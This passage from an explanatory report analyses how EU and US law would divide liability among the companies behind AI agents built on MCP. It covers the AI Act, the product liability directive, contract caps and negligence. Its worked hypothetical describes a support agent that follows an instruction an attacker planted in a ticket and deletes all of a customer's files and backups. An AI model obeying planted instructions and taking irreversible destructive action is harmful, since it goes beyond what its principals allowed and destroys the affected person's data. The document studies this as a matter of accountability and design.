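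Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Its transparency rules took effect the same day and require chatbots and other interactive systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI. AAIF notes that this requirement doesn't cover an agent that communicates only with another machine. The rule therefore wouldn't have made Comet's Assistant identify itself to Amazon's website.

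The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply on the same day, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Hosts change every few weeks, so many would probably lose the exemption quickly, though companies will argue about which changes are significant.

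The same law splits the supervision of agents between the AI Office and national authorities. With some exceptions, the AI Office has exclusive authority where one corporate group makes both the model and the system, so it would normally supervise OpenAI's Codex. When Cursor runs an Anthropic model, a national authority supervises Cursor and the AI Office supervises the model, so both would have to work out why the agent failed if something went wrong.

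### An agent with tools from three firms

Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, argue that MCP fragments accountability. The AI Act bases duties on the relationship between a provider and a user, but an agent's decision may involve a host from company A, a data server from company B and a tool server from company C. Each company follows its own policies, and tracing a mistake means collecting evidence from all three. Gaire and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how liability passes between them.

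Suppose an employer's hiring agent runs in A's host, reads applications through B's server and sends rejections through C's. B's server returns an old application, and the agent rejects the wrong person. Hiring is a high-risk use, so A must have written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical help it needs. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule.

The Act is written on the assumption that A knows its suppliers. With MCP, the employer can connect B's server long after buying A's host, and A may never have heard of B. B doesn't need an agreement if it publishes its server under an open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages developers of such tools to document them.

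For the travel assistant, the problem is simpler than Gaire and colleagues suggest. The hotel's server probably follows fixed rules, so it isn't an AI system, and the assistant isn't high-risk. The hotel therefore has no duty under the AI Act to check a cancellation. Railway would have had none either, even though it was the least-cost avoider in the PocketOS case. Publishing a specification and open-source libraries doesn't make MCP's maintainers providers of anybody's agent. AAIF tells companies that following an open specification doesn't prove legal compliance, so using the protocol doesn't relieve them of their duties.

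Scholars disagree about how serious these gaps are. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a "distributed yet coordinated" system in which duties to share information pass down the supply chain. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, warns that model makers have limited duties to help when a serious incident involves a use that isn't high-risk or a model without systemic risk. The first description fits a hiring agent whose maker chose all the parts, while CERRE's fits most agents that book travel or write code.

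*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a June 2026 article, builds on four principles for dividing duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. By at least two, control and capability, a cloud host should be partly responsible for making deletions reversible. Other EU laws cover part of the gap. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require commercial software to meet security standards and will place lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects.

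### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from their defective products, even if they took all reasonable care. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write them into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

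A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and how other connected products may affect it. A warning doesn't make a dangerous product safe. A better product on the market doesn't by itself prove a defect, so an agent isn't defective just because a competitor's agent resists more prompt injections.

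If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from the manufacturer of either one, and the manufacturers can then divide the cost between themselves. This could apply to a host and the model inside it. But the host's maker is liable only for defects in components that it supplied or agreed to. Making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, doesn't count as agreement. If a customer adds a third party's MCP server to her assistant, the host's maker probably isn't liable for faults in that server. It could still be liable for selling a host with no protection against malicious servers, since such servers are foreseeable.

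The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. In the dispute over MCP's launch commands, the company selling the application would therefore be liable if a non-profit supplied the library. The MCP specification is probably not a product, because the directive excludes information.

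The law also makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records. The court will presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product lacks logging that the law required. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works.

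Under the directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Data that the owner uses for work, even partly, is excluded. PocketOS therefore could not have claimed for its database. Purely financial losses don't count either, so a traveller with a cancelled booking or a shopper with the wrong shoes would need another legal basis for a claim. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made negligence claims easier to prove.

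### The American reliance on contracts

No general federal law in the US divides responsibility for an agent among the companies behind it. The oldest relevant rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, if the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

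These laws mainly make automated contracts enforceable, so they tend to hold users to what their agents agree to. The 1999 act lets a person cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent and had no chance to correct it. If her own assistant orders forty boxes of paper instead of four, it's less clear that she made the error. The Ninth Circuit also treated Comet's Assistant as a tool, but only in deciding who had accessed Amazon.

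Companies also use contract terms to place responsibility on users and limit their own liability. Anthropic's consumer terms from October 2025 make users responsible for their instructions and for the actions Claude takes in response. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is higher, so a user on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240. In the EU, however, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the new directive.

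Contract terms don't automatically bind people who never agreed to them. A person harmed by someone else's agent can sue for negligence. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its own conduct was reasonable or that someone else was at fault.

Standards can influence what courts consider reasonable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents, limit their access and link each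 action to the person who authorised it. NIST's standards are voluntary, but a claimant could cite one as evidence that a careful company would have done more.

### A hijacked agent deletes a customer's records

In a hypothetical case, a storage company uses a support agent that can restore and delete customers' files. A software firm sells the agent, which runs on a large provider's model and reaches the storage system through a non-profit's open-source MCP server. An attacker sends a support ticket containing a planted instruction. The agent follows the instruction and deletes all of one customer's files, including the backups.

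| Possible defendant | EU, private files | EU, business files | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage company | Contract; product liability if its own software was defective | Contract, subject to any valid cap | Contract, usually with a cap; perhaps negligence |
| Agent's maker | Product liability, without proof of fault | National negligence law | Negligence; product liability is uncertain |
| Model provider | Product liability, if the model was defective | National negligence law | The same claims, but harder to prove |
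| Non-profit behind the server | Probably exempt from product liability | Negligence in theory | Negligence in theory |
| Attacker | Liable, if anyone finds them | Liable | Liable |

If the customer is a private person in the EU who lost family photographs, her best claim under the directive is against the agent's maker. She has to prove the loss, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The attacker's part in the deletion doesn't reduce the maker's liability. The maker could argue that nobody knew how to discover the defect at the time, but this defence looks weak because researchers have documented prompt injection for years.

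The parties would mostly argue about whether the agent was defective. Its maker would say that every model sometimes follows a planted instruction, so the public can't expect perfect resistance. The customer would do better to argue that the agent should never delete one person's files because of a stranger's ticket without confirmation. That fault is in the limits around the model, which the maker could have fixed with ordinary software. The model provider would probably agree with her, because the directive excuses a component's manufacturer if the defect came from the design of the finished product.

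Even if she wins, she may not get much. The directive covers material losses such as the cost of restoring files, while compensation for distress depends on national law. She may also have a claim under EU data protection law if the storage company failed to secure her personal data.

If the files were a shop's accounts, the directive wouldn't apply. The shop would sue the storage company under their contract, which may cap the damages. It would need to prove negligence under national law to win damages from the agent's maker or the model provider, and usually couldn't rely on the directive's rules that help claimants with evidence. Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act itself gives the shop no right to compensation.

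In the US, both customers would start with the storage company's terms. They would have to show that the company broke a promise, and the terms often limit what they can recover. To win a negligence claim against the agent's maker, they would need to prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to act reasonably, and that this failure caused the loss. The maker would blame the attacker, and the customers would reply that the attack was foreseeable. Many states also bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

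Product liability could spare claimants from proving carelessness, but American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of the chatbot Character.AI, in a case about a teenager's suicide. A court might treat a claim over deleted files differently. US claimants can usually demand more documents from the other side than Europeans can, but few people would pay for that process over lost photographs.

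### Which companies the new proposals would burden

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These duties all fall on model providers. Outside evaluators might have noticed the open internet connections in Anthropic's tests, but they would have had no reason to examine PocketOS's token.

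David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies shape rules to suit themselves. The plan would constrain Anthropic too, but a company of its size can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a small competitor can. Whether the plan would keep competitors out depends largely on which developers it covers. Even if Sacks is right, the tests could still make models safer.

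In April 2026, US and allied security agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which is addressed to organisations that adopt agents. The NSA refers readers to that guidance in its own advice on MCP, and tells organisations to choose maintained servers, review their code and separate sensitive data from other work. The NSA also warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. Its advice suits a bank with a security department better than a company like PocketOS, which would have to review code written by much larger firms.

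OpenAI's proposal spreads the burden more widely by making developers, hosting services, deployers and users each secure what they control. But neither Amodei's plan nor the NSA's advice would require a cloud host to delay deletions or offer tokens limited to one operation. NIST's work on identity could at least help the host recognise that a request came from an agent, and a law or contract could then specify what the host must do.
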